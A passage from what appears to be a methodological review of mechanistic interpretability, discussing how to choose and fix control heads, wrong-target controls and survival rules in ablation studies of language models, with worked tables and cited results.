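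The discovery data have the opposite fault, because they hide most of the difference between real and useless heads. Both kinds of head had to pass the discovery threshold, and the useless heads that passed had unusually large positive errors. All of them passed the same threshold, so useless heads average 2.06 standard errors in the discovery data whether or not they later replicate. The table gives the average measured effects, in standard errors, for heads that passed discovery.

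| Type of head | Discovery data | Replication data | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless, replicates | 2.06 | 2.06 | 0 |
| Useless, fails to replicate | 2.06 | −0.11 | 0 |
| Real, replicates | 2.54 | 2.54 | 1.90 |
| Real, fails to replicate | 2.54 | 0.93 | 1.90 |

A real candidate's true lead over a useless control is 1.90. It appears as 0.48 in the discovery data and 2.65 in the replication data, and only the third set gives the right figure. Non-replicated controls therefore require three separate sets of prompts: one to screen the heads, one to divide them into candidates and controls, and one to compare the groups. The bottom row also shows that real heads among the controls are a problem, because those that fail replication look weak in the replication data but are as strong as the real candidates on new prompts.

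Splitting a fixed number of prompts into three equal sets makes the standard error on each set about 1.7 times as large as on all the prompts together. For synthetic tasks such as copying, a researcher can generate more prompts. Where data are scarce, the larger error may outweigh the benefit of the harder controls.

Three sets of data are also not enough if one of them is needed for another purpose. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* used 60 per cent of its data to train sparse autoencoders, 20 per cent to match features with the tokens they seemed to predict, and 20 per cent for ablation. For 45 per cent of the matched features, ablation harmed predictions of the feature's own token significantly more than other predictions. The same was true of 0.5 per cent of control features with similar activity. The other 55 per cent of the matched features could serve as non-replicated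 controls, but only on a fourth set of data, because the third had been used to determine which features failed.

### The least important and the most negative heads

Some researchers instead take controls from the bottom of the ranking. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, studied how models represent a task such as naming a country's capital. They recorded each head's average output on prompts that made the task clear, either with examples or with an instruction. They scored each head by how much inserting this average raised the probability of the right answer on an uninformative prompt. They then summed the averages of the 20 highest-scoring heads and inserted the sum into the model on a prompt that did not state the task. In the best models, the sums from instruction prompts raised accuracy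 from below 20 per cent to above 50.

Prompts with examples and prompts with instructions mostly identified different heads, so Davidson and colleagues built mixed vectors, using heads found with one kind of prompt and their outputs on the other. Vectors that combined heads found with instructions and outputs from examples generally worked better than the reverse. To check that this asymmetry did not come from using arbitrary heads, they also built control vectors from the heads with scores closest to zero and from the heads with the most negative scores. The near-zero vectors were indistinguishable from no intervention, and the negative-score vectors often lowered accuracy below the level without intervention.

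These results show that scores for single heads predict what a sum of 20 heads will do, which was not certain. But the heads were chosen for having no effect, so the results don't establish what randomly chosen heads would do. The difference may be small in this study, since the median head's score with examples in Llama 3.2 3B was about 0.0000004, compared with an average of 0.014 for the top 20. Still, the median can be near zero when positive and negative scores balance, and a few random sets might have included influential heads.

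In an ablation study, the most negative heads are even easier controls to beat than heads with no effect, because ablating them raises the score and widens the gap between candidates and controls.

Negative heads may also be part of the mechanism under study. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examined one such head in the eleventh layer of GPT-2 small. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. In "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the logit for a second "love", which makes the right answer, "war", more likely. The head improves the model's predictions overall, but in the task with Mary and John it lowers the logit for the right name.

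When McDougall and colleagues ablated the three main name-copying heads, this head and another negative head had less copying to suppress, which accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair. A negative control should have no causal link to the behaviour, but a head that responds this directly to the candidates does have one.

### Controls in a model of galaxies

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) had a failed candidate and a set of controls, but kept them separate. The model, AION-1, estimates a galaxy's redshift, which indicates its distance, from an image of the galaxy and its brightness in several colours. Ablating one head in the first layer lowered R², the share of variation in redshift that the model predicts, by 0.052, from 0.931. This was a far larger effect than ablating any other head they tested.

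Zhang and colleagues looked for similar heads in later layers by estimating the effects of all 144 heads with a fast approximation. They flagged five heads whose estimated effect on the dustiest fifth of the galaxies exceeded 0.0083, then ablated each one. Four heads exceeded the threshold again, and the researchers called these confirmed. The fifth had an effect of 0.0075. They apparently used the same galaxies for both steps, so the ablations checked the approximation but did not test the heads on new data.

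They next tested whether the important first-layer head works through the confirmed heads. For each later head, they removed the first-layer head's output from only that later head's input and measured how much of the 0.052 loss this reproduced. The largest share was 7.1 per cent among the confirmed heads and 0.16 per cent among the eight controls. In each of four layers, the two heads with the smallest estimated effect on the dustiest galaxies served as controls.

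Changing the input to such a head could hardly alter the prediction, so the low figure for the controls was almost certain in advance. The controls' outputs made little difference to the estimated redshift, even though removing the input changed those outputs by 49 to 79 per cent of their original size, compared with 79 to 105 per cent for the confirmed heads.

These easy controls can only make the confirmed heads look more important by comparison, so they would be a poor basis for claiming that those heads are important relays. They do not bias the comparison towards what Zhang and colleagues concluded, which is that none of the heads they tested carries most of the effect. The figure of 7.1 per cent supports that conclusion without any controls.

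The label "failed" can be misleading. The fifth flagged head would have served as a non-replicated control despite having a small but real effect. On the dustiest galaxies, the 95 per cent interval for its effect was 0.0062 to 0.0089, which includes the threshold of 0.0083 and excludes zero. On all the test galaxies, its effect was 0.0022, also clearly above zero.

### What similar studies suggest

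No published study appears to use components that failed replication as controls for those that passed, so the case for this rests on argument. Some studies have suitable failures but choose other controls. *ObserverBench* ablated 32 heads individually and kept eight. It took its controls from heads that scored low on copying, and matched them to the eight on layer, key-value group, attention and output size. The 24 rejected heads would have needed sorting before they could serve as controls, because the study kept at most two heads per layer and may have rejected some effective heads only because of that limit.

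The closest comparison is with sparse autoencoder features that don't reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They called a feature stable if at least 95 per cent of the other autoencoders contained a similar one, and unstable if at most 5 per cent did.

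Unstable features were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Removing the unstable features still did much less harm to the model's predictions, so a candidate component could easily have shown a larger effect than controls chosen from among them.

However, the unstable features were not just noise, because those from different dictionaries lay in much the same region of the model's internal vectors, which each dictionary had divided up differently. A feature can therefore fail to reappear even though the information it carries is present every time. This result does not transfer directly to controls, because non-replication in this study means absence from a retrained dictionary, whereas a non-replicated control has failed to show an effect on new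 prompts. It does suggest that a researcher who uses failed features as controls should check whether those features overlap with the candidates' directions, since ablating an overlapping feature would remove part of what the candidates contribute.

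## How do wrong-target controls test whether an effect is specific?

A wrong-target control can identify a list of heads whose ablation only causes generic damage, which even non-replicated controls may miss. The researcher ablates the same candidates and scores a different behaviour, answer or kind of input that they should not affect. If ablation lowers that score about as much as the original one, the candidates' effect is not specific to the original behaviour.

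### Four measurements

Suppose the target is copying and the wrong target is addition. Ablating the candidates may harm copying more than addition only because copying is the more fragile task. In that case, ablating random heads should harm copying more too. The full design therefore needs four measurements:

| Components ablated | Effect on copying (target) | Effect on addition (wrong target) |
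|---|---|---|
| Candidates | a | b |
| Controls | c | d |

specificity = (a − b) − (c − d)

With many control sets, the researcher calculates c − d for each set and ranks a − b among these values to get a p-value. Testing specificity takes more data than testing a alone. If a and b each have an independent standard error of 0.05, a − b has a standard error of about 0.07, and reducing that to 0.05 takes twice as many prompts for each task.

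The formula assumes that generic damage adds a fixed amount to each effect, however damaging the heads are, which may be wrong. Suppose any disturbance harms copying 1.5 times as much as addition. Candidates that lower the addition score by 0.30 then lower the copying score by 0.45, and controls that lower the addition score by 0.02 lower the copying score by 0.03. The specificity is 0.15 − 0.01 = 0.14, although none of the heads has a specific role. Comparing the ratios a/b and c/d reveals the problem, since both are 1.5.

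A researcher can also choose control sets that harm the wrong target as much as the candidates do, and then compare the effects on the intended target. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) removed parts of language models and measured how well the remaining model predicted brain activity. One removal damaged general text prediction so badly that the loss of brain prediction might have been a side effect. The paper proposes comparing removals that do equal harm to text prediction, and varying how much is removed to see whether the two losses rise together. These controls are matched only on the wrong target, so they don't break the rule against matching on the effect under test.

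### Floors and ceilings

A wrong target is useful only if its score has room to fall. In the next example, ablation lowers the right answer's logit by 2 relative to a single wrong answer on every prompt of three tasks, so the damage is equal in all three. Within each task, the right answer's lead over the wrong one varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1.5. The tasks differ only in the average lead.

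| Task | Average lead before ablation | Fall in accuracy | Fall in log-probability on an average prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 2 | 40.9 points | 0.57 |
| Easy wrong target | 6 | 0.4 points | 0.02 |
| Hard wrong target | −5 | less than 0.1 points | 1.99 |

When measured by accuracy, the damage looks specific to the target whichever wrong target the researcher uses. Accuracy on the easy task is near its ceiling, so the right answer still ranks first after losing 2 logits, and accuracy on the hard task is already at its floor. Log-probability also understates the damage to the easy task, but it makes the hard task look more affected than the target. The logit difference falls by 2 in every row only because the example defines the damage in those units. Real damage may not be equal on any scale, so choosing a wrong target of similar difficulty is safer than correcting for difficulty afterwards.

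The wrong target should also have the same format as the target. If the target is a list of words to copy and the wrong target is a sum in digits, a head that helps the model read lists will look specific to copying. A list such as "Monday Tuesday Wednesday" would be a closer match, because it also consists of single words but its next word does not appear earlier in the text.

### Copying and addition in GPT-2 small

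Huang used copying as the target and addition as the wrong target. Each copying prompt listed four common words, then repeated the first three, so the correct next word was the fourth. The addition prompts asked for the sum of two numbers from 1 to 20. None of the 200 addition prompts were used to choose the candidates.

The five candidate heads passed the tests that involve only copying. This was almost certain beforehand because the ranking of the heads was stable. Their average effect on the log-probability of the right word in held-out prompts had a 95 per cent interval of 0.353 to 0.474 nats (units of the natural logarithm), while the layer-matched sets averaged 0.051 nats.

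The table adds the wrong target. The effects on addition follow from the specificity figures that Huang reports.

| Model | Heads | Effect on copying | Effect on addition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Candidates | 0.412 | 0.273 | 0.139 |
| GPT-2 small | Random | 0.029 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| DistilGPT2 | Candidates | 0.586 | 0.094 | 0.492 |
| DistilGPT2 | Random | 0.080 | 0.057 | 0.023 |

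In GPT-2 small, the candidate heads harmed addition about 15 times as much as random heads did. The difference between the tasks was 0.139, which was above the random average, but 77 of the 1,000 random sets had a difference at least as large (p = 0.078). Huang then repeated the procedure once with 500 prompts per task, having committed in advance to report the result. The difference fell to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274.

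The ratios are even less favourable to the candidates. Their effect on copying was 1.5 times their effect on addition, compared with about 1.6 times for random heads. The ratio for random heads is imprecise because it divides one small average by another, but there is no evidence here that the candidates favour copying more than other heads do. Huang also compared specificity only with heads drawn from the whole model. Layer-matched sets would have been a fairer comparison, since four of the five candidates are in the first two layers.

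In DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the candidate heads instead passed the control on both the ratio and the difference between effects. Intervening on them harmed copying six times as much as addition, compared with 1.4 times for random heads. No random set matched the candidates' difference of 0.492 between the two effects (p = 0.001).

Addition was a poor choice of wrong target for both models, because neither answered a single sum correctly. GPT-2 small gave the right sum an average log-probability of −7.44, which is worse than the −3.66 it would get by guessing equally among the 39 possible sums. A change in that score after ablation may show how ablation affects the model's predictions for the text after an equals sign, but it is weak evidence about arithmetic. Copying accuracy was near its ceiling in GPT-2 small but lower in DistilGPT2, at 90.0 per cent. Huang did not try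 other wrong targets.

Huang averaged the effects of ablating single heads, so the test does not show how ablating all five together would affect either task. The comparison also depends on correct ablation. In DistilGPT2, as in GPT-2 small, the faulty ablation method selected five entirely different heads, so a researcher who used it would have tested the wrong heads for specificity.

### Selecting components for the wrong target

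A researcher can use the same selection procedure to find heads for addition and test those heads on copying, instead of testing the copying candidates on addition. Like the candidates, these controls are the strongest heads for some task, so they are likely to be in influential layers and to have large outputs without any deliberate matching.

The two approaches can disagree, as in this invented example:

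| Heads selected for | Effect on copying | Effect on addition |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Addition | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Disrupting the copying heads harms addition almost as much as it harms copying, so those heads do not serve only copying. But disrupting the addition heads hardly affects copying, so copying depends on particular heads and not on whichever heads matter most for other tasks. The complete table lets a researcher compare results in two ways. Each row keeps the heads the same, so differences in layer or output size cannot explain differences along it. Each column keeps the task the same, so differences down it cannot come from one task's score having more room to fall.

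*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the column comparison. Its "specificity gap" is the drop in a task's accuracy from ablating that task's own circuit, minus the average drop in the same task's accuracy from ablating other tasks' circuits. A gap near zero means that ablating the task's own circuit reduces accuracy about as much, on average, as ablating another task's circuit. Because circuits for different tasks may share components, the study also separates the components shared by a pair of circuits from those found in only one of them, and measures how much the unshared components affect their own task and the others.

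*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) fills in such a table for 46 tasks and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, Han and colleagues wrote pairs of problems that differed slightly but had different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated every neuron's importance with a fast approximation to patching one problem into the other, and selected the top 0.1 per cent. Then, while the model did each of the other 45 tasks, they replaced those neurons' activations with the activations from the other problem in the pair.

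| Neurons selected for | Fall in accuracy on other tasks of the same kind | Fall in accuracy on other kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The average falls across all tasks and models were 25.9 and 2.5 per cent. The column comparison showed the same pattern, with each kind of task depending much more on its own neurons than on those selected for the other kinds.

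Floor and ceiling effects are an unlikely explanation. Han and colleagues kept only problems for which the model answered both versions correctly, and required it to do so on at least 60 per cent of each task's problems. Average performance was also similar across the four kinds of task, at 81 to 85 per cent.

The replacement method could make a neuron look specific to language even if the model used it in both tasks. For example, a neuron that distinguishes singular from plural nouns may have the same activation in both versions of a physics problem, so swapping one activation for the other would change nothing. But Han and colleagues obtained similar results with zero ablation and mean ablation, which do not depend on a difference between the two versions.

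### Targets that share a mechanism

These results also show that a wrong target can mislead when it shares neurons with the original task. A researcher who selected neurons for addition and chose computer code as the wrong target would probably find that ablation harms both, and might conclude that it causes generic damage, even though the two tasks may use the same mechanism. Tasks of the same kind shared 12.9 per cent of their top neurons on average, compared with 3.0 per cent for tasks of different kinds.

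Good wrong targets are hard to find because tasks that closely resemble the target in format and difficulty are more likely to share its mechanism, while unrelated tasks tend to differ in other ways too. Testing one similar task and one distant task helps. If intervening on a candidate affects the similar task but not the distant one, the candidate may serve a broader function than the researcher claimed. If it affects both, then probably either the intervention causes generic damage or the candidate does work that most tasks need.

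Tasks can also look related because they share vocabulary. Physics problems mention objects, and social problems mention people and feelings, so neurons might group the tasks by topic without taking part in the reasoning. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, which represents such words but did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from reasoning but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another. Topic alone therefore does not seem to explain why the larger models' neurons separate the kinds of reasoning.

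An average over many wrong targets can also hide an exception. If ablation lowers the score by 0.90 on one wrong target and by nothing on four others, the average is only 0.18. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, used the largest effect instead:

selectivity = effect on the target − largest effect on any other type of question

Quirke studied three models, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral, each with seven to eight billion parameters. Quirke used 25 questions of each of six types: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of numbers such as being odd, dates, clock times and facts. For each model and type, Quirke ranked heads by selectivity and ablated the top five together. In 13 of the 18 cases, ablating the heads mainly affected questions of their own type. In two others it also noticeably harmed performance on other types, and in the remaining three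 the heads failed the test.

Mistral's arithmetic heads were among the failures. Ablating them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.951 on arithmetic, a large effect, but by 0.953 on another type of question. Ablating one first-layer head alone lowered the arithmetic score by 0.877, but its selectivity was 0.001. Comparing it only with random heads on arithmetic could easily have made it look like an arithmetic head.

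Comparing the target effect with the largest wrong-target effect makes the test strict, because noise raises the maximum. If a head affects all six types equally and the errors are independent, the largest of the five measured effects on other types averages 1.16 standard errors above the true value, so the expected selectivity is negative. Selecting heads by their selectivity has the opposite bias, because the top heads rank high partly through noise that raised their measured selectivity. A fair estimate needs new prompts for both the target and the wrong targets.

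Whether an effect looks specific can depend on the metric. Intervening on Qwen's five arithmetic heads lowered log-probability by 0.364 on arithmetic questions and by at most 0.051 on other types. But when Quirke ablated the leading head and let the model write its answers, 9.2 per cent of the arithmetic answers changed from right to wrong, compared with 10.0 per cent for the most affected other type. Most of the newly wrong answers in that other type were to questions about clock times, which also involve adding and subtracting, so the head may still be specific to arithmetic in a broad sense.

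### A third name

The wrong target can also be another answer to the same prompt. Dahiya and Blondin studied the period early in training when Pythia models usually give "John" a higher logit than "Mary" in the store sentence. At the 160M model's worst checkpoint, though, its top prediction was some other word on nearly 99 per cent of prompts. They replaced the outputs of heads that seemed to cause the preference for John, and the logit difference between Mary and John rose. But this difference can rise without Mary becoming a likelier answer. Suppose the logits are 10 for Mary, 11 for John and 9 for Alice, who is not in the sentence, and the replacement changes them to 10, 9 and 9.8. The difference between Mary and John rises by 2, from −1 to 1, but some of the probability that John loses goes to Alice.

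Dahiya and Blondin therefore added a stricter score, the three-name margin:

margin = logit(Mary) − the larger of logit(John) and logit(Alice)

In the example it rises by only 1.2, from −1 to 0.2. The test needs no second task, so the format and difficulty match exactly.

The study used separate prompts for four purposes:

| Prompts | Use |
|---|---|
| Selection | Keep a head if replacing its output raises both the three-name margin and the probability of the right name |
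| Validation | Rank the heads that remain, then fix the list |
| 64 pairs of names, no name repeated | Average each head's output to make the replacement |
| 192 other pairs of names, one name repeated | Measure the effect |

Selection required only that both changes be positive, however small. The validation stage ranked the heads but apparently removed none, since the final lists were as long as the lists after selection. Some heads on the lists may therefore do nothing. These would dilute the measured effect but could not create one on the evaluation prompts.

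The table shows the effect of replacing the selected heads' outputs in four models, each at the checkpoint where it preferred the repeated name most often. Positive numbers are improvements, and brackets give 95 per cent intervals.

| Model | Mary minus John | Three-name margin |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | +0.804 (0.529 to 1.132) | +0.501 (0.209 to 0.846) |
| Pythia 160M, trained separately | +0.180 (0.004 to 0.362) | +0.115 (−0.072 to 0.292) |
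| Pythia 410M | +0.285 (0.179 to 0.388) | +0.226 (0.103 to 0.345) |
| Pythia 1B | +0.381 (0.165 to 0.640) | +0.139 (−0.064 to 0.404) |

All four models improved on the first score. They all improved less on the stricter score, and in two of them the interval for that improvement included zero. Dahiya and Blondin therefore claim only that the heads weaken the preference for the right name over the repeated one. The intervals are rough because they account for differences between sentence templates, and the evaluation used only three or four groups of templates.

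A third name does not rule out every kind of generic damage. These models start with a negative logit difference, which averaged −0.753 in the main 160M model, so damage that makes all names equally likely would raise both scores towards zero and look like an improvement. Control heads are needed to rule this out. A comparison on other prompts tested the selected heads against 200 matched control sets. In the main 160M model, the selected heads raised the three-name margin by 0.410, and the best control set raised it by 0.054. In the separately trained model, the figures were 0.240 and 0.250, and the p-value of 0.015 implies that two of the 200 sets did at least as well as the selected heads.

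Dahiya and Blondin also tested whether the heads carry a particular name. At the first mention of the repeated name, they replaced only the value vectors that the selected heads read, using vectors from a sentence with a different name there. If the heads carry the name itself, the original name's logit should fall and the substitute's should rise. In the main 160M model, the original name's logit fell by 2.025 and the substitute's rose by 2.257. Both logits moved in the same directions in the other three models. Damage that merely made the names more alike would not consistently favour the inserted name.

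### Moving a computation to another prompt

A stronger claim is that a head's output specifies which computation the model should perform. Quirke tested this with pairs of prompts that differed in the computation, such as a source prompt asking for the time three hours after two o'clock and a target prompt asking for the time three hours before. Quirke saved the head's output on the source prompt and inserted it while the model processed the target prompt. If the output specifies addition, the model should become more likely to answer five o'clock.

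The source's answer may become more likely for other reasons, and each control tests one of them:

| What the researcher inserts | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Output from a prompt with the same computation but different wording | Anything from another prompt has this effect |
| Output from a prompt with the same answer but a different computation | The head carries the answer, not the computation |
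| The target prompt's own output | The procedure itself disturbs the model |
| A random vector of the same size | Any change of this size has this effect |

The same-answer control is needed because a prompt contains clues to both its answer and its computation. For example, an addition prompt and a multiplication prompt can both have the answer 9. If inserting the head's output from each prompt raises the logit for 9 by the same amount, the head has not transferred addition.

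Quirke's figures give no evidence that Qwen's leading head for clock times transfers addition from one prompt to another. Qwen's clock-time heads had seemed a good case for transfer. Ablating the top five lowered log-probability by 1.875 on questions about clock times and by at most 0.486 on other types, and restoring the leading head's output at the prompt positions repaired 82 per cent of the harm from ablating that head. When Quirke moved this head's output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, which more than tripled its probability. But it rose by 1.338 in the same-computation control. Quirke reports no intervals for these figures, so the difference between the two increases may be noise.

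Mistral's heads for comparing numbers failed a same-answer control. Inserting the top five heads' outputs from a prompt with the opposite comparison lowered accuracy from 73.0 to 64.5 per cent, but inserting outputs from prompts with the same answer lowered it even more, from 72.5 to 60.0 per cent. Other heads had almost no effect when their outputs were inserted into a different prompt. Inserting the output of Mistral's leading head for dates changed the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by 0.001, even though restoring that output in the original prompt fully reversed the damage from ablating the head.

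Quirke ran the full set of controls on about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation, leaving out factual questions, and found no clean transfer in any of them. This negative result is informative only if the method can detect a transfer, so Quirke also tested cases where one should succeed. When a Qwen prompt did not specify the task, adding a vector that represents the task raised the success rate from 26.7 to 80.0 per cent. The same vector had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite task, which is closer to the main test.

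A small model trained on addition and subtraction provided a better check, because its prompts specified the computation. In one of three training runs, an inserted vector made the model switch computations for 94 per cent of prompts, compared with 33 per cent for the best random vector. In the other two runs, the model did not develop a compact internal signal that could be moved. The experiment also intervened on the residual stream, not on a head's output. The failure to transfer a computation between the larger models' heads may therefore mean that the heads do not carry it, or that this kind of intervention cannot override an explicit request.

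## When should controls be fixed, and how do they decide which candidates survive?

A researcher should fix the controls before measuring anything on the final prompts. Choosing them later can determine how many candidates stay on the list, even when none of them should.

Suppose that 20 candidate heads are no different from their controls, and that a candidate stays on the list if its effect exceeds the control's. The survival rule, which states what a candidate has to beat, then determines the length of the list:

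| What each candidate must beat | Chance of survival | Average survivors out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One control drawn at random | 1/2 | 10 |
| The easiest of five controls | 5/6 | 16.7 |
| All five controls | 1/6 | 3.3 |
| All of 20 controls | 1/21 | 0.95 |

The easiest control to beat is the one with the smallest effect. A researcher who draws up to five controls for each candidate, stopping at the first one it beats, will also keep 16.7 candidates on average.

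These figures assume that the candidate and its controls are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of their effects is equally likely. A candidate then has a one in six chance of ranking below all five controls, so it beats the control with the smallest effect five times in six. Candidates selected for their large effects are not exchangeable with random heads, and more of them will survive.

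The average number of survivors does not depend on whether the candidates share controls, but the spread does. If each of the 20 candidates has its own random control, between 6 and 14 survive about 96 per cent of the time. If all 20 share one control, every number of survivors from 0 to 20 is equally likely.

### Choosing controls after seeing the results

The choice matters just as much with real heads. *Characterize Then Distill* studied how Qwen3-14B assigns diagnosis codes to hospital records. It ablated heads at the point where the model writes the first letter of a code and measured how much of the model's preference for that letter was lost. A loss of more than 100 per cent means the model now prefers a different letter.

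| Heads ablated | Highest-ranked heads | Random heads | Lowest-ranked heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62% | 0% | −36% |
| 40 | 124% | 4% | 89% |
| 100 | 160% | 9% | 157% |

With eight heads, the lowest-ranked heads are the easiest control to beat. With 100 heads, they do almost as much harm as the candidates, because a set that large includes heads with big generic effects. A researcher who chose the control after seeing the results could make both comparisons look excellent by using the lowest-ranked heads for the small set and random heads for the large one. *Characterize Then Distill* reports both controls at every size.

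Matching circuits by size can reverse a comparison with random controls. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched GPT-2 small for the circuit that chooses between Mary and John in 15,840 ways, each combining published options for ablation, scoring and other steps. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a short description, such as "early layers, distributed". Two analyses gave different descriptions 73 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for random circuits, so the real circuits looked less stable than random ones. However, random circuits with 1,000 or more connections touched every component and always got the same description. Among circuits of equal size, the real ones looked more stable, with descriptions differing 27 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for random ones.

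*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out, for a different kind of experiment, that such choices multiply. Three ways of matching controls, two kinds of ablation, two scores and five random seeds give 60 possible analyses. If a useless candidate had an independent 5 per cent chance of passing each one, it would pass at least one 95 per cent of the time. Real analyses are not independent, so the true figure is lower, but still far above 5 per cent.

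A rule written in advance can leave the same freedom if it depends on the result. For example, Xu advises drawing more control sets only when the first has a large or unexpected effect. If the first set happens to be easy to beat, it therefore remains the only control, but if it happens to be hard to beat, more sets are drawn. Drawing a fixed number of sets treats both cases the same way.

### Mean, percentile or maximum

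A survival rule needs controls because many heads have some effect almost anywhere. *Characterize Then Distill* also ran its test at points in the text where the model was not choosing a code. After correction for the number of tests, 309 of 1,600 heads had a significant positive effect there and 282 had a significant negative effect.

A researcher can require a candidate to exceed the controls' mean, a high percentile or their maximum. The next table compares these rules for 99 control heads, assuming that errors are independent and normal, a real candidate has a true effect of 3 standard errors, and useless heads have no effect. The percentile rule requires a rank p-value of at most 0.05, so at most four controls may match or exceed the candidate.

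| Rule | Useless candidate survives | Real candidate survives | …if one control is equally strong | …if one control has an effect of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the mean | 50% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Percentile | 5% | 90% | 88% | 88% |
| Above the maximum | 1% | 68% | 44% | 8% |

The maximum rule depends on the strongest control. If one important head is included in the control pool by mistake, the rule rejects most real candidates, however weak the other 98 controls are. The same mistake hardly changes the results of the percentile rule, and it changes those of the mean rule even less. But the mean rule is far too lenient on its own, so a researcher who uses it should also require the candidate's lead over the control mean to be statistically significant.

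Strong controls do occur in practice. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) looked for the components that carry a misleading hint's influence when a model explains its answer. In one test, a single randomly chosen component reproduced 104 per cent of the full effect. Under the maximum rule, hardly any candidate could beat a control pool that contains such a component.

With 19 to 38 controls, the percentile and maximum rules keep the same candidates, because a candidate must beat every control to reach a rank p-value of 0.05 or lower. A researcher needs at least 39 controls to keep a candidate that one control matches or beats.

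### Passing one kind of control or all of them

A study may use several kinds of control, such as layer-matched heads, non-replicated heads and a wrong target. Suppose it uses three, their results are independent, and a useless candidate has a 5 per cent chance of passing each, while a real one has an 80 per cent chance.

| Rule | Useless candidate survives | Real candidate survives |
|---|---|---|
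| Pass at least one | 14% | 99% |
| Pass all three | 0.01% | 51% |

In practice, the results of different controls are correlated, because several comparisons use the same measured effect of the candidate. Requiring a candidate to pass any one control therefore differs less from requiring it to pass all of them than it would if the results were independent. Researchers still need to correct for the number of controls tried if they report whichever one a candidate passed, but not if they require it to pass all of them.

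In Kadir and Sonntag's steering tests, four of the 12 lists of heads survive if they only have to beat the attention-matched controls, but none survive if they also have to beat the controls matched on layer alone.

Eftekharizadeh required a claim to meet every condition. In one model, changing the internal vector along a direction that encoded the hint had a clearly larger effect than changing it along a random direction with similar geometry. But a direction fitted with the same procedure to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. The rule, fixed in advance, allowed less than 50 per cent, so the claim failed even though it had passed the easier random-direction control.

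Adding conditions can also make a rule impossible to satisfy. In *What Survives Control Calibration?*, Uyar tested proposed explanations of how a network computes its output. To pass, an explanation had to be practically as good as the best one found, beat about 95 per cent of matched controls on held-out data, and keep its lead on prompts of a different form. Uyar tried 120 possible explanations each for GPT-2 small, a small transformer and an artificial system with a known mechanism, and none passed.

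In all three cases, the best explanation was ineligible because there were too few controls at its level of complexity. No other explanation came close enough to the best to qualify, so nothing could have passed. Even the true explanation of the artificial system only tied with its controls. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether the explanations were wrong, and Uyar recommends checking that a rule accepts a known true answer before relying on it.

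### What "deterministic" requires

A deterministic rule gives everyone who runs it the same controls. "We drew random heads from the same layers" is not deterministic, and neither is "we chose similar heads". Three kinds of rule can be:

| Rule | What the researcher has to write down | Luck that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded random draw | Control pool and its order, random-number generator, software version, seed | Which heads the seed happens to select |
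| Nearest match | Measures and their scales, order of matching, tie-break | Whether the nearest heads happen to be unusually weak or strong |
| Every eligible set | Control pool and matching conditions | None from drawing |

A seeded draw is reproducible if the other details are fixed too, since the same seed can select different heads if the pool is listed in a different order. Huang recorded the seeds, software versions and file hashes (short codes that change if a file changes), then repeated each of three runs. The new result files were identical to the old ones except for the time stamp.

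Someone can try five seeds, publish the control that is easiest to beat, and still provide a script that reproduces it, so reproducibility does not show that the researcher chose the seed fairly. One remedy is to take the seed from a public source of random numbers at a stated time after publishing the protocol.

Under a **nearest-match rule**, the control each candidate gets can depend on the order in which a researcher matches the candidates. Suppose candidates A and B have output sizes of 5.0 and 5.4, and the three available controls have sizes of 4.3, 5.3 and 6.0. The 5.3 control is nearest to both. Matching A first leaves B with the 6.0 control, while matching B first leaves A with the 4.3 control. The protocol therefore has to state the matching order and a tie-break, such as choosing the lower-numbered head. If it matches on both attention and output size, it also has to state the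 relative weight of each.

**Testing every eligible set** needs no seed or tie-break, but there are often too many sets to test. The practical alternative is a frozen list of many random sets. A single fixed set prevents the researcher from choosing an easy control afterwards, but it may be easy or hard to beat by luck. A list of 99 sets largely avoids both problems, provided that the researcher uses all of them. If 20 useless candidates share 99 frozen controls and must reach a rank p-value of 0.05, one survives on average, with a standard deviation of about one.

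A deterministic method can also make results look more stable than they are. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) narrowed Pythia-410M's heads to 192, then 48, then at most 12. Under some conditions it found the same heads with all five seeds. The paper notes that the search involved no randomness under those conditions, so the agreement doesn't test whether new prompts would give the same heads.

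### A panel of eight heads

*ObserverBench* gives a complete example of a frozen selection from the 784 heads of Qwen2.5-7B. Each prompt listed three pairs, such as "A red, B blue, C green", and later repeated one of the letters. The score was the logit of the correct colour minus a kind of average of the logits of the other two.

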